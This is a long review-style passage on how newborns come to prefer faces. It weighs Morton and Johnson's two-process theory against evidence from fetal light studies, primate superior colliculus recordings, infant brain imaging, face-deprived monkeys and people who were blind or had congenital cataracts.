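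### Learning in the first hours and days

Babies learn about faces quickly. Reynolds and Roth describe an experiment in which 45-hour-old babies preferred their mother's face to a stranger's after spending about four hours with her. In another, newborns preferred their mother's face only if they had heard her speak since birth. If a few hours are enough to learn one face, they might also be enough to learn the general layout of faces.

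The main evidence against this explanation is the age of the babies in the tracking experiments. Those in Goren, Sarty and Wu's study had only minutes to learn, and the delivery staff and experimenters wore partial face masks. Morton and Johnson also reasoned that a learned preference should grow with age. Among the 41 babies in the second tracking experiment, the preference was slightly weaker in older babies, though this could have been chance, and among 20 babies on their second day of life it was clearly weaker in the older ones. In another experiment, newborns failed to carry over what they had seen of a solid object to a flat picture of it, so seeing a mother's face might not help a baby recognise a drawing.

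The case for learning is stronger for slightly older newborns. In *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026) showed adult and newborn faces to White babies in France who were two to five days old. The 21 babies who saw White faces upright preferred the adult faces, with a large effect of 0.95 standard deviations. Another 22 babies who saw Chinese faces and 23 who saw the White faces upside down showed no preference.

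Damon and colleagues favour learned familiarity over an inborn bias towards a certain facial structure or feature, because the preferred faces resembled those these babies had presumably seen most, which were upright and belonged to White adults. An inborn liking for some feature of adult faces would not easily explain this pattern, since Chinese adults also differ from Chinese newborns in their facial proportions, and an upside-down photograph contains the same features as an upright one.

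That conclusion is convincing for the choice they tested, but both pictures in each pair were faces. A template with three blobs would respond to either, so the experiment leaves open why a baby a few minutes old prefers a face to a scrambled one. The result is a bigger problem for the view that the inborn template is detailed. *Visual perception in the newborn infant* (Slater, 2002) argues that newborns start with a template much richer than three blobs, and gives their preference for attractive faces as part of the evidence. A few days of looking at people might also produce that preference.

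Learned familiarity does not easily explain another result. Simion and Di Giorgio report that newborns in an earlier study showed no preference between faces of their own and other ethnic groups, and that a preference appeared only some months later. If babies a few days old have learned enough about White adults to prefer them to White newborns, one might expect them to prefer White adults to Chinese adults too. Damon and colleagues' groups were small, and comparing all four kinds of face directly in the same babies would help settle this.

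### Testing babies before birth

A fetus has never seen a face, so a preference for face-like patterns before birth could not have been learned from faces. In *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017) tested for this preference by shining three red dots of laser light through the mother's abdomen. The dots formed a triangle, with two at the top in the face-like pattern and one at the top in the inverted pattern. An experimenter moved each pattern slowly away from the centre of the fetus's view five times while an ultrasound scan recorded the fetus's head. On average, the fetuses turned towards the face-like pattern 1.14 times and towards the inverted one 0.52 times.

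Reid and colleagues tested 83 fetuses at 33 to 36 weeks of pregnancy but analysed only 39. They excluded 13 for poor images and 29 that seemed to be asleep. They explained only in a later correction that two more recordings were corrupted.

Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, argued that three problems cast doubt on the conclusion: decisions in the analysis, the behaviour of the fetuses, and what happens to light as it passes through the mother's body. The last may be the most serious, because tissue scatters light. Two of the critics said the fetuses might have seen something like an egg-shaped blob, according to The Daily Beast's *The viral fetuses recognize faces theory is wrong*.

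Reid and colleagues calculated that a dot would spread to about 12 millimetres across after passing through 30 millimetres of tissue. The dots were 15 millimetres apart, so they would just have stayed separate. But in one case the tissue was nearly 70 millimetres thick, and by the same formula the dots would have spread to about 28 millimetres each and merged. The average thickness was 27 millimetres, so the formula, if it is accurate, predicts separate dots for a typical fetus. Marco Del Giudice, whose estimates of light in the womb Reid and colleagues had used, told The Daily Beast that both the study and the criticism relied on "very limited data and a certain amount of guesswork".

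Another weakness is that the experimenter holding the light knew which pattern it was showing, although the people who counted head turns did not. The experimenter might have pressed harder with one pattern, though Reid told Discover, for its article *Visual Face-preference in the Human Fetus?*, that extra pressure would probably have made the fetus move more in general and spoiled the images. But the experimenter also controlled the speed and path of the light by hand.

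Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response to Scheel et al* that the criticisms did not undermine their findings. Reissland, a member of the original team, has since been more doubtful. In *Testing fetal abilities*, Reissland, Wood and colleagues (2020) found that the mother's mental health and the growth of the fetus affected responses to the lights, and wrote that this called earlier results into question.

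Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025), in *At First Sight*, used a similar light but tracked the lens of the fetus's eye on ultrasound. In 17 fetuses at 37 weeks, the eyes moved on 66 per cent of trials with the face-like pattern and 52 per cent with the inverted one. Each fetus saw each pattern only five times, so the difference is less than one extra eye movement per fetus. The paper gives an effect size of 1.95, but its test statistic implies about 0.8. They then compared fetuses at 26, 31 and 37 weeks and found a similar difference at all three ages. Each of these groups had only eight or nine fetuses, after the team had excluded more than half of those it recruited at the two younger ages.

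The new measure does not rely on head turns, which are difficult late in pregnancy when there is little room to move. But Ronga and colleagues could not tell where the light was relative to the fetus's gaze, so they counted eye movements in any direction and did not measure whether the eyes turned towards the pattern. The experimenter again knew which pattern the light was showing, and the doubts about scattering apply here too.

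Even if both fetal results are correct, they don't support a face template over a preference for top-heavy patterns. In a summary for the International Congress of Infant Studies, Ronga's team acknowledges that it did not compare the face-like pattern with a top-heavy pattern that was not face-like. Both studies also used bright dots on a dark background, and Farroni's newborns showed no preference when the patterns had that kind of contrast. Reid and colleagues cite a computer model of fetal vision that responded most strongly to this contrast, but nobody has explained why newborns would lose the preference.

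### How much is settled

The most secure result is still that newborns' eyes follow a moving face further than a thoroughly scrambled one in the tracking test, even in the first hour after birth, when they have had very little chance to learn. The fetal studies cannot add much to this until they are replicated with an experimenter who does not know which pattern is being shown.

Researchers still disagree about whether the detector responds specifically to faces or to a wider class of patterns that includes them. Dong and Zhang (2026) posed this choice in the title of their editorial, *Origins of neonates' face preference*. The answer may matter less for a baby's later learning than the long dispute suggests. Simion and Di Giorgio, who favour general biases, think these biases are enough to make babies look at faces often, and Morton and Johnson's template only has to do the same.

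## The two-process theory and the brain routes behind it

Newborns follow a moving face further than a scrambled one, lose that preference after about a month, and begin to prefer still pictures of faces at about two months. In 1991 Morton and Johnson proposed that this sequence comes from two mechanisms. Conspec turns the newborn towards face-like patterns, and Conlern, a learning system, acquires detailed knowledge of faces. In their theory, Conspec shapes later development by determining what input Conlern receives.

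### How the two mechanisms divide the work

Conspec only needs to be precise enough to pick out a parent's face from the other things a baby commonly sees. When something at the edge of the baby's vision looks like a face, the baby turns towards it. Most face-like things near a newborn are real faces, so turning towards them gives the developing cortex many views of faces.

Conlern is whatever system acquires and keeps knowledge from those views. It learns for about two months before it strongly influences where the baby looks. Then the cortex takes control of looking and suppresses the older pathways that contain Conspec, and the baby no longer follows faces further than it follows other patterns.

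This would explain why the early experiments gave conflicting results. At one month, Conspec still makes babies follow a moving face, but Conlern has not learned enough for them to prefer a still one. By two months the results have reversed, because Conlern now makes babies prefer the still face and Conspec has lost most of its influence.

If the theory is right, older babies should prefer faces for different reasons than newborns do. Kleiner's newborns preferred a hybrid picture with a face's amplitudes to one with its phases, which carry the arrangement of the face's parts. Kleiner and Banks found that eight-week-olds preferred the picture with the phases. Morton and Johnson concluded that babies had by then learned enough about the structure of a face, through Conlern, to find it in that picture, and that the newborn's template was too crude to do so.

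Hearing may develop in a similar way. Muir and colleagues found that babies turned towards a voice or a rattle almost every time at birth, only 40 per cent of the time at 80 to 100 days, and almost every time again at 120 days. At 120 days they also turned about twice as quickly as before, which suggests that a new mechanism had taken over rather than that the old one had recovered.

Morton and Johnson supposed that Conlern is a general learner rather than a special system for faces, and that it comes to know faces because babies look at them so much. They cite Diamond and Carey's work with dog-show judges. People are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces, and judges with at least ten years' experience of a breed had similar trouble with upside-down dogs, but only of that breed.

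Bushnell and colleagues showed babies less than two days old their mother's face beside a stranger's, and the babies looked at their mother 60 per cent of the time. This was a problem for the theory from the start, because learning was already affecting where the babies looked weeks before Conlern was supposed to have any influence. Morton and Johnson suggested that the babies were using the mother's hairstyle or the outline of her face, and that Conlern might need dividing into subtypes if the finding held up. Later experiments also found early preferences for the mother, so the shift to Conlern at two months cannot be as sharp as the theory's outline implies.

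### Whether Conspec does more than direct attention

Morton and Johnson considered four ways in which Conspec might affect Conlern. In the simplest, the two have no direct connection in the brain. Conspec turns the baby's head, and Conlern learns about whatever is then in view. In the second, besides directing the baby's attention, Conspec might signal Conlern to learn whenever something matches the template. Conspec might also filter what reaches Conlern, or the two might be a single mechanism that learning gradually refines.

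They thought a single mechanism was unlikely, because gradual refinement would not produce a dip at one month. They could not tell which of the other possibilities was true of babies, although experiments had ruled out a strict filter in chicks.

The tracking tests cannot show whether babies have a "learn now" signal, because they measure only how far babies turn. A better test would give babies equal time with a face and an equally complicated toy, then check whether they had learned more about the face.

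### Eye contact and a route that persists in adults

Two decades later, Johnson and colleagues revised the theory. They still proposed that Conspec depends on the superior colliculus, the mammalian version of the optic tectum. They argued that signals pass from there to the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain, and on to the amygdala, without first going through the visual cortex. They also proposed that this subcortical route still helps adults detect and process faces. Researchers had generally assumed that it was inactive in adults or had only an indirect influence.

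Some of the evidence comes from how quickly adults respond to faces. When they look at natural scenes, their eyes can start moving towards a face after 100 to 110 milliseconds, which Johnson and colleagues consider too fast for the cortical areas that process faces. Adults also turn faster towards a face-like pattern with dark features on a light head than towards the same pattern upside down or with its contrast reversed, much as newborns do.

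Other evidence comes from comparing the two halves of an eye's visual field. The half nearer the ear, called the temporal field, is thought to send stronger input to the colliculus, and the half nearer the nose to send stronger input to the cortex. Simion and colleagues covered one of each newborn's eyes and showed face-like patterns to the other. The babies preferred these patterns only in the temporal field. Adults, too, turned faster towards face-like patterns only when they appeared in that field.

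The revision adds eye contact to what the route detects. In Senju and Johnson's fast-track modulator model, the subcortical route detects that someone is looking straight at the viewer and then changes how cortical areas process the face. The prefrontal cortex adjusts this effect to suit the task and the social setting. Newborns prefer faces that look at them to faces that look away, and in a patient blind from damage to the visual cortex, the amygdala responded more to direct gaze than to averted gaze. But a blurred face that looks straight ahead may simply match the face template better than one that looks away. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether gaze has its own detector.

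In the revised theory, Conlern is also no longer a wholly unbiased learner. The cortex's existing structure and connections favour certain areas for learning about faces, and those areas specialise gradually, reaching an adult-like organisation only after the age of ten. The subcortical route may help determine which areas these are by activating them when a face is present. The route would then do more than turn the baby's head, which brings the theory closer to the "learn now" signal. However, the evidence that the route changes cortical activity comes mostly from adults and does not show that it guides learning in newborns.

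### Recordings from the colliculus and pulvinar

Recordings from single neurons are more direct evidence of where a detector is than reaction times and visual fields. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few neurons in the macaque pulvinar responded specifically to face-like patterns in less than 50 milliseconds. The laboratory that ran this experiment then recorded from 605 neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) reports that 216 of them responded to the pictures. These neurons responded sooner to three dark blobs on a bright oval than to photographs of faces, line drawings or simple shapes, and blurring the pictures made no difference. This is close to what the theory predicts for Conspec.

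A neuron might respond to such a pattern because of its parts rather than their arrangement. To test this, Le, Le and colleagues showed two adult macaques line drawings of eyes, eyebrows and a mouth (*A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, 2020). The features were either arranged as a face or scattered at random within the same outline. On average, the 146 neurons responded sooner and more strongly to the face-like drawings than to the scrambled ones. This was true whether the outline was a circle, a square, a star or a shape like a rice scoop, and whether the features were dark or light.

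But the neurons responded about as strongly to upside-down faces as to upright ones. Newborns prefer upright faces, and a detector that responds equally to both cannot explain that preference. The neurons' combined activity contained more information than their average response strength. Among the 32 neurons that responded best to the centre of the visual field, the pattern of activity distinguished upright, inverted and scrambled drawings between 50 and 100 milliseconds after they appeared. The colliculus may therefore have the necessary information, but this does not show that the animal uses it to turn towards upright faces.

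Location in the visual field is another difficulty. Newborns show their preference mainly when a pattern is off to one side, but the neurons that Le and colleagues recorded for the edges of the visual field did not clearly separate faces from scrambled drawings in the first 100 milliseconds. The neurons for the centre did so much better. The monkeys had also seen faces all their lives and had practised telling these drawings apart until they were right 96 per cent of the time, so their responses could be inborn, learned or both.

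The colliculus may not be specialised for faces either, and may instead detect objects of many kinds. *Saccadic “inhibition” unveils the late influence of image content on oculomotor programming* reports that Bogadhi and Hafed found collicular neurons can respond more to objects in general than to visual noise.

### Whether the colliculus depends on visual cortex

Richard Krauzlis's laboratory at the US National Eye Institute ran a more demanding test, reported in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed two adult macaques 150 photographs of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the five categories for contrast, size, and coarse and fine detail, and placed most of the pictures to one side of where the monkey was looking.

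The 222 neurons began to respond after about 40 milliseconds. By 60 milliseconds, about half of them responded differently to different categories of picture, and nearly all of these responded most to faces. A computer program could use the neurons' activity at that point to tell faces from other pictures with 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Face-selective areas in the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond more to faces than to any other category tested.

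The program was much worse at telling upright faces from inverted ones, getting 59 per cent right from the early part of the response and 67 per cent from the later part. It was better at telling monkey faces from human faces, with 69 per cent right early and 89 per cent later. So the early response in the colliculus is a good basis for finding a face among other objects but a poor one for telling upright faces from inverted ones, the comparison researchers have used most often to test newborns.

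The laboratory then tested where the early response comes from. Signals from the eye can reach the colliculus directly, or they can pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay to the visual cortex, and return from the cortex to the colliculus. Yu and colleagues silenced part of this relay with muscimol, a drug that does not affect nerve fibres passing through the area. If the direct route carried the face signal, the early preference should have remained.

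Instead, the colliculus largely stopped responding to all pictures. The monkeys failed to look towards 90 per cent of targets in the affected part of the visual field, compared with 13 per cent before the injection. The neurons the team could follow throughout still fired normally when the screen was blank, so the drug had not simply shut them down. The relay has no known direct connection to the colliculus in primates, so the most likely path runs through the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eye. The team did not silence that area, but a simple model of it, using filters for edges of different sizes and angles, separated faces from other pictures about as well as the early response in the colliculus did.

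In adult macaques, then, the early face response depends on the visual cortex, which goes against the route in the revised theory. This dependence also weakens the argument from visual fields. Researchers took adults' advantage in the temporal field as a sign that signals were going directly from the eye to the colliculus, but in these monkeys the direct connection could not produce the response on its own. The same advantage in newborns is therefore weaker evidence for a direct route than it was.

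The amygdala of the patient with the damaged visual cortex still responded to gaze, which is harder to explain. Pessoa and Adolphs attribute such remaining abilities to connections from the geniculate relay and to undamaged parts of the visual cortex. A brain that has adjusted to an injury may also use routes that a healthy brain does not.

The result does not show what happens at birth. A newborn's visual cortex is immature, so the direct connection might matter more until the cortex takes over, or the route through the cortex might already work well enough. Morton and Johnson claim only that Conspec can work before the primary visual cortex is fully mature, not that the cortex is inactive in newborns, and they cite evidence that one-day-olds can tell how a bar is tilted. If simple edge filters are enough to find a face, an immature cortex might provide them. As the psychologist Vlad Ayzenberg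 points out in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, the same experiment in newborn monkeys would settle the question.

The onward connection to the amygdala is also uncertain. It matters because it could let a crude detector affect fear or reward as well as direct attention. Soares, Maior and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Detector/First Responder*, note that researchers have traced a complete path from the colliculus through the pulvinar to the amygdala in other mammals, but that the evidence in primates comes from brain scans that infer connections indirectly. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, have since found one group of neurons in the primate colliculus with an early preference for threatening faces and another with a later preference for fearful ones. These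 signals would be useful to the amygdala, but the finding does not show that they reach it.

### Faces in the infant cortex

The other half of the original theory is that Conlern starts as a general learner. That claim is at best incomplete if parts of the cortex respond specially to faces at birth.

In a 2019 experiment, Buiatti and colleagues compared babies' responses to face-like and top-heavy patterns using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The babies were one to four days old and watched the patterns slowly appear and disappear. Upright face-like patterns produced a stronger response than inverted ones. The estimated sources of this response included cortical areas that overlap with those adults use for faces, so the cortex is evidently involved within days of birth. But Johnson and colleagues had already interpreted early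 cortical responses to faces as support for their revision, since a subcortical detector might be activating the cortex. An EEG response cannot show whether the cortex or a subcortical detector detected the face.

An experiment with even younger babies is less informative. Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, showed newborns a photograph of one woman for a minute, then mixed it with photographs of 50 other women and a chessboard. Only 11 babies, about five hours old on average, provided usable recordings. Their EEG responses differed between the familiar face and the new ones. But the first photograph was of the same woman for every baby, so some feature of it, rather than its familiarity, could have caused the difference.

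Brain scans of slightly older babies seemed at first to favour gradual learning. Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe's *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* reviews an experiment in which babies four to six months old watched films during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The areas that respond to faces in adults already responded more to faces than to landscapes, but they responded just as strongly to objects as to faces. In macaques, the same areas preferred faces to landscapes at 30 days but became selective for faces only at about 200 days.

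Kosakowski, Saxe and colleagues later found face-selective responses from two months of age. Powell and colleagues had already warned that fMRI might miss early responses, partly because babies in a scanner see a small picture in a mirror. EEG has had a similar problem. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, showed 46 babies six pictures a second. Every sixth picture was a face, so any brain activity that repeated once a second must have come from a difference between the faces and the other pictures.

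One study showed babies a set of photographs from earlier studies and a new set with brighter pictures, larger objects and plainer backgrounds. The younger half of the babies, aged 100 days on average, responded selectively to faces only in the new set. The older half, aged 162 days on average, responded selectively to faces in both sets. Some earlier studies may therefore have failed to find a response in young babies because the pictures were hard for them to see. In adults, scrambling the new pictures removed the response, so it probably does not come just from the pictures' colours and contrast, but the babies did not see the scrambled versions.

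These results show specialisation much earlier than the first scans suggested, but they don't show that it precedes experience. The youngest baby in Rekow and colleagues' study was 57 days old and had presumably spent most of its waking life looking at people. Fast learning from seeing so many faces would produce the same result as a cortex already prepared for them. The newborn EEG results are better evidence for preparation, although even babies a day or two old have had some time to learn.

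### Why babies might want to look at faces

Powell and colleagues consider three explanations for why face areas form where they do. One is that parts of the visual cortex may already respond more to curved shapes, coarse detail and the centre of vision. A parent's face has all these properties up close, so it would repeatedly activate the patch where these preferences overlap, and that patch would gradually specialise in faces. This explanation relies only on well-established features of the cortex, but it does not explain why babies choose to look at faces, or why their cortical responses to faces are stronger on the right side when the simple preferences are the same on both.

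A subcortical template could explain the choice, either by turning the baby's head toward faces or by sending signals directly to the part of the cortex that becomes a face area. Powell and colleagues point out that there was no direct evidence for such a template in the primate brain. The scans of infant macaques, for example, showed no preference for faces in the amygdala, although a negative result from an infant scan is weak evidence.

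Their own proposal is that babies look at faces because they enjoy interacting with people. When a baby coos and its mother coos back, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain where the two halves meet, responds to the exchange. Its activity could shape face areas indirectly, by making the baby look at faces more, or directly, through connections to the visual cortex.

This proposal cannot easily explain why babies turn towards a drawing minutes after birth, since a drawing never responds and they have had hardly any time to learn that faces do. It is more convincing for the following weeks, when a newborn that already turns towards faces will find that some of them smile, talk and answer back. It also supplies a reward, which Conspec lacks. The template could bring the baby to the face, and the enjoyment of company could then give the baby a reason to stay. If so,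 the reward would come from how people behave rather than from the three-blob pattern.

### What depends on the detector's location

If newborns' detector turns out to need the visual cortex, several parts of the theory fail. The decline in tracking at two months would need an explanation other than the cortex suppressing a separate system. Suggestions that a faulty subcortical route contributes to autism would also need rethinking, but not necessarily abandoning. Krauzlis suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit* that problems with the colliculus's preference for faces might play a role in autism, even though that preference depends on the cortex.

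A detector that takes its signals from the visual cortex could also drift as the cortex learns, though the drift might be small if the detector uses only simple edge filters and these settle early. Le and colleagues think the subcortical pathway may change less with experience than the cortex does. That stability would be useful in a detector that guides learning, because the detector would keep responding to the same patterns while the learner changed.

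The idea that a crude bias supplies a learner with faces could be right even if this account of the anatomy is wrong. It requires that newborns turn towards faces more than towards most other things, as the tracking tests indicate, and that they learn from what they then see, as their early preference for their mother indicates. It is also compatible with a cortex that has some built-in preparation for faces, unless that preparation is enough for face areas to develop normally in an animal that never sees a face.

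## Monkeys and people who grew up without seeing faces

The two-process theory predicts that an animal raised without seeing faces should still prefer a face to other things the first time it sees one, because it has a template for faces. The same animal should have no face areas in its cortex, because the cortex learns about faces only from examples. Raising animals without letting them see faces therefore tests the theory more sharply than any experiment with ordinary babies.

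The chicks with masked keepers had face-selective neurons after 8 to 12 days without faces. Monkeys develop much more slowly, so their deprivation has to last for months, and their carers have to keep them healthy and sociable while hiding every face.

### Two groups of monkeys

In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys then saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces, and they could tell individual faces of both species apart. A crude innate template would predict the preference, but it should not be enough to distinguish individuals. Sugita concluded that monkeys can process faces without any experience of them.

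Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They raised three rhesus macaques for about a year without letting them see faces, except in pictures during test sessions. These sessions took up at most two hours a week and included no faces until the monkeys were 90 days old. People in welders' masks played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogate mothers. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, but the three could hear and smell them, and they saw plenty of hands and bodies. Four control monkeys lived with other monkeys.

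Brain scans showed that by about 200 days of age, the control monkeys had four or five face areas along a groove in the temporal lobe. The deprived monkeys' scans showed weak, scattered preferences for faces over objects, or none. To check whether these preferences were consistent, the team compared scans of the same monkey, leaving out spots that responded more to objects. The maps of face responses correlated at 0.72 across scans in the control monkeys and at 0.02 in the deprived ones, whose few face-preferring spots were evidently in different places each time.

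The deprived monkeys lacked only the face areas, and had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. The region where face areas usually form still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

The monkeys also looked freely at a large set of pictures, 19 of which contained prominent faces and hands. In those 19, all four control monkeys looked more at the faces and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues inferred that monkeys learn to look at faces, though the study had only seven monkeys and the experimenters knew which ones had been deprived.

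### Whether the two results conflict

According to Arcaro and colleagues, Sugita's statistics do not support an inborn preference for faces. His deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but neither this difference nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. Both results were significant in his control monkeys. This is a good reason to doubt that the deprived monkeys preferred faces, but it doesn't show that they had no preference. The experiment may have been too small to confirm a real one.

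The studies also differed in what the monkeys could look at besides faces. Sugita's monkeys could look at a face or an object, whereas the pictures that Arcaro and colleagues analysed contained hands, and people had fed and played with their monkeys by hand since birth. A strong learned interest in hands could easily outweigh a weak inborn preference for faces over objects. Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that the contrast of the eyes and mouth in photographs varies with the lighting, so they recommend showing schematic face-like patterns as well.

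Age may matter more. Powell and colleagues treat 450 days of a macaque's life as comparable to about five human years, which makes a 90-day-old macaque roughly equivalent to a one-year-old child. Human babies stop following faces further than other patterns at about one month. By 90 days, then, Conspec should have lost its influence on a macaque, and if the monkey has seen no faces, Conlern has learned nothing that could replace it. The two-process theory therefore predicts what Arcaro and colleagues found. Sugita's result is harder for the theory to explain, because his monkeys were at least six months old.

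Babies born with dense cataracts in both eyes provide evidence that the early preference does not simply expire with age. In *Infant face preferences after binocular visual deprivation*, Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues tested seven such babies within an hour of their first focused sight, three aged between 5 and 12 weeks and four older. The babies looked more at three squares arranged as a face than at the same squares upside down, as newborns do but sighted babies of their age do not. None of the four older babies preferred a face with normal contrast to one with reversed contrast, though sighted babies do by that age. The sample was very small, and the babies may have preferred top-heavy patterns rather than faces.

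If experience ends the early preference, it could be experience of seeing faces or of seeing anything at all. The babies had lacked both, whereas the monkeys had lacked only faces. Both groups of monkeys should therefore have lost the preference if seeing anything ends it, and kept it if only seeing faces does. Something else must explain why one group would prefer faces and the other would not, if the difference is real.

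The results may differ because the species did. Sgadò and colleagues note that Sugita's animals were Japanese macaques, which preferred both monkey and human faces, while rhesus macaques strongly prefer faces of their own species by three months. *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys* reports that rhesus infants looked more at rhesus faces than at those of other species from birth, and that this later reversed. But the two species are closely related, and it seems simpler to explain the difference by the fact that only one of the tests included hands.

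A defender of inborn face knowledge could also argue that the deprived monkeys had it at birth and lost it through lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues reply that if a tendency to look at faces survives only in animals that see faces, it is weak and hard to distinguish from a learned one. They think defenders have qualified the idea of inborn face areas so heavily that hardly any result could refute it.

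An experimenter could test the idea, at least for looking, by showing faces to some deprived monkeys in their first days and to others only later. Arcaro and colleagues showed their monkeys no faces for 90 days, to maintain the deprivation, so they couldn't test how the monkeys responded to faces during the period when a template should matter most. Sgadò and colleagues cite research on three-week-old rhesus monkeys raised without faces as support for a coarse early representation that experience soon refines.

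### Face areas from a map of the visual field

The finding that monkeys raised without seeing faces lack face areas is firmer than the finding that they lack interest in faces. It rules out the idea that the cortex develops normal face areas whatever the animal sees. But if experience creates these areas, it is puzzling that they appear in nearly the same places in every normal monkey. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) explains this with a map of the visual field that is present in the brain at birth.

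In this map, neighbouring parts of the cortex handle neighbouring parts of the visual field. The map repeats from one visual area to the next, up to the region where face areas later form. Neurons for the centre of the visual field each cover a small patch of it, and those for the edges cover large ones. Many of these neurons fire most for a short line and less when a line extends past the ends of their patch. A tight curve bends away before it reaches the ends, so neurons for the centre come to favour small, curved shapes, and neurons for the edges favour long, straight ones.

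Experience then changes the map. A monkey tends to look straight at faces and sees the scenery around them at the edges of its vision. Frequently active connections strengthen, and neurons with similar inputs cluster together. A patch that at first responds to anything round, including a clock, gradually responds more to faces and less to round things the animal seldom sees or has no use for.

The account fits the deprived monkeys well. Their maps of the visual field were normal, and their scene areas lay in the part of the map that represents the edges of the visual field, as in control monkeys. The account also covers areas that respond to things too recent to have influenced evolution. People who can read, unlike those who cannot, have an area for text in a consistent location. Young monkeys trained to tell human symbols apart developed symbol areas in consistent places, and children who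 played a lot of Pokémon developed areas that respond to its characters.

Powell and colleagues doubted that the map is enough. They argued that hands should have taken over the regions that usually respond to faces, because the deprived monkeys looked at hands a great deal. But the strongest hand responses were deeper in the groove, in a part of the map further from the centre of vision. Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade replied in *Cortex Is Cortex* that the usual face region in these monkeys did respond more to hands than to other categories, even though the peak response was elsewhere. They would not expect a bigger shift, because the control monkeys had seen hands too. The original experiment also measured only where the monkeys looked in pictures, so it doesn't show that they spent most of the day looking at hands.

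Livingstone and colleagues largely accept Powell and colleagues' other objection, that the map does not explain why babies look at faces in the first place. They suggest that infants discover that faces are informative, and that the superior colliculus helps at first because it responds more strongly to things in the upper visual field. They support the idea of an early subcortical influence on looking but reject a template for faces, partly because the contrast between the eyes and the rest of the face differs among human populations and other primates.

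So the map account still relies on a crude subcortical bias to expose a general learner to faces. It differs from Morton and Johnson's theory on whether that bias is for faces or for any busy pattern high in the visual field, and the experiments with top-heavy squares did not settle this.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara defend the idea of an innate face detector. They point out that the monkeys' missing face areas are in the cortex, while the detector may lie below it, and that a brain scan could overlook face-selective neurons that are few and scattered. The second point is plausible, since Arcaro and Livingstone themselves mention face-selective neurons in macaques less than six weeks old, long before scans show a face area. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also note that the control monkeys looked at faces before they had face areas, and suggest that a separate detector was responsible, but these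 monkeys could equally have learned in their first weeks that faces matter.

They also ask why the centre of the map would favour the curves and detail of a face if it had not evolved for seeing them. This is their weakest argument, because the preference for curves follows from how neurons for central vision handle short lines, and detailed central vision is useful for finding food as well as faces. Their best evidence remains the face-selective neurons in chicks that had never seen a face. The map account does not readily explain those neurons, though a chick's forebrain may not work like a monkey's cortex.

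### Faces known by touch and sound

People blind from birth have no experience of seeing faces in the centre of the visual field. Yet Arcaro and Livingstone report brain-scan studies in which face-related touch or sounds, whistling in one case, activated areas of their visual cortex analogous to those that respond when sighted people see faces.

Many researchers take this to mean that the areas are reserved for faces in advance, whichever sense perceives them. The information would then reach the visual cortex from higher areas that combine the senses. This would fit Powell and colleagues' proposal that the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in enjoying company, guides the growth of face areas. Livingstone and colleagues object that in macaques this region has weaker connections with the face areas than with the surrounding cortex.

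Arcaro and Livingstone think that maps explain the results from blind people too. The brain also has maps of the body surface and of sound, and they suggest that all these maps grow in alignment. The centre of the visual field would line up with the face on the body map and with low-pitched sounds, and signals could pass between matching places when sight is missing. They are speculating about this particular pairing, but the general idea has some support. Blind people's visual cortex keeps its map of the visual field, and researchers can identify natural sounds from activity along that map.

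The results from blind people cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the participants were adults with decades of experience of voices and of their own and other people's faces. They do show that a brain can learn to treat faces as a category, in roughly the usual place, without ever seeing one. A visual template could not have supplied the examples for this learning, because it had no visual input.

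The monkeys did not show the same result, even though they could hear other monkeys and feel their own faces. This may be because seeing hands, toys and masks shaped their visual cortex, whereas a blind person's visual cortex has no sights competing for the space.

### When the faces come late

The monkeys that never saw a face came to look first at the hands of the carers who fed and played with them. Food and play directed this learning, since a face template, if they had one, had no chance to do so. An infant with a crude face detector and a separate source of reward can therefore still find its carers when the detector fails, though it will recognize them by different features.

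Arcaro and Livingstone write that the monkeys did get to see faces after their year without them, but that their face areas never became as strong as those of normally raised animals. This could be because a sensitive period had closed, or because these monkeys still saw fewer faces than others do.

Sugita found signs of a sensitive period that experience seemed to end. After the deprivation, he let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. The monkey soon became good at telling apart faces of the species it saw, but then had marked difficulty with faces of the other species. The order of experience mattered as well as the amount, because the first faces a monkey saw shaped what it could learn later.

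Human cataract patients can detect faces normally years after treatment, but have lasting trouble with some of the details. *The effect of early visual deprivation on the development of face detection* (2013) found that patients aged 9 to 20 were as fast and accurate as other people at finding a face in pictures reduced to patches of black and white. In a similar group of adults, however, two early brain responses to faces were larger than normal, and the difference increased with the time a person had gone without sight. *Early visual deprivation from congenital cataracts disrupts activity and functional connectivity* (Grady, Mondloch and colleagues, 2014) found abnormal activity across the brain's face network in young adults who had their cataracts removed in infancy.

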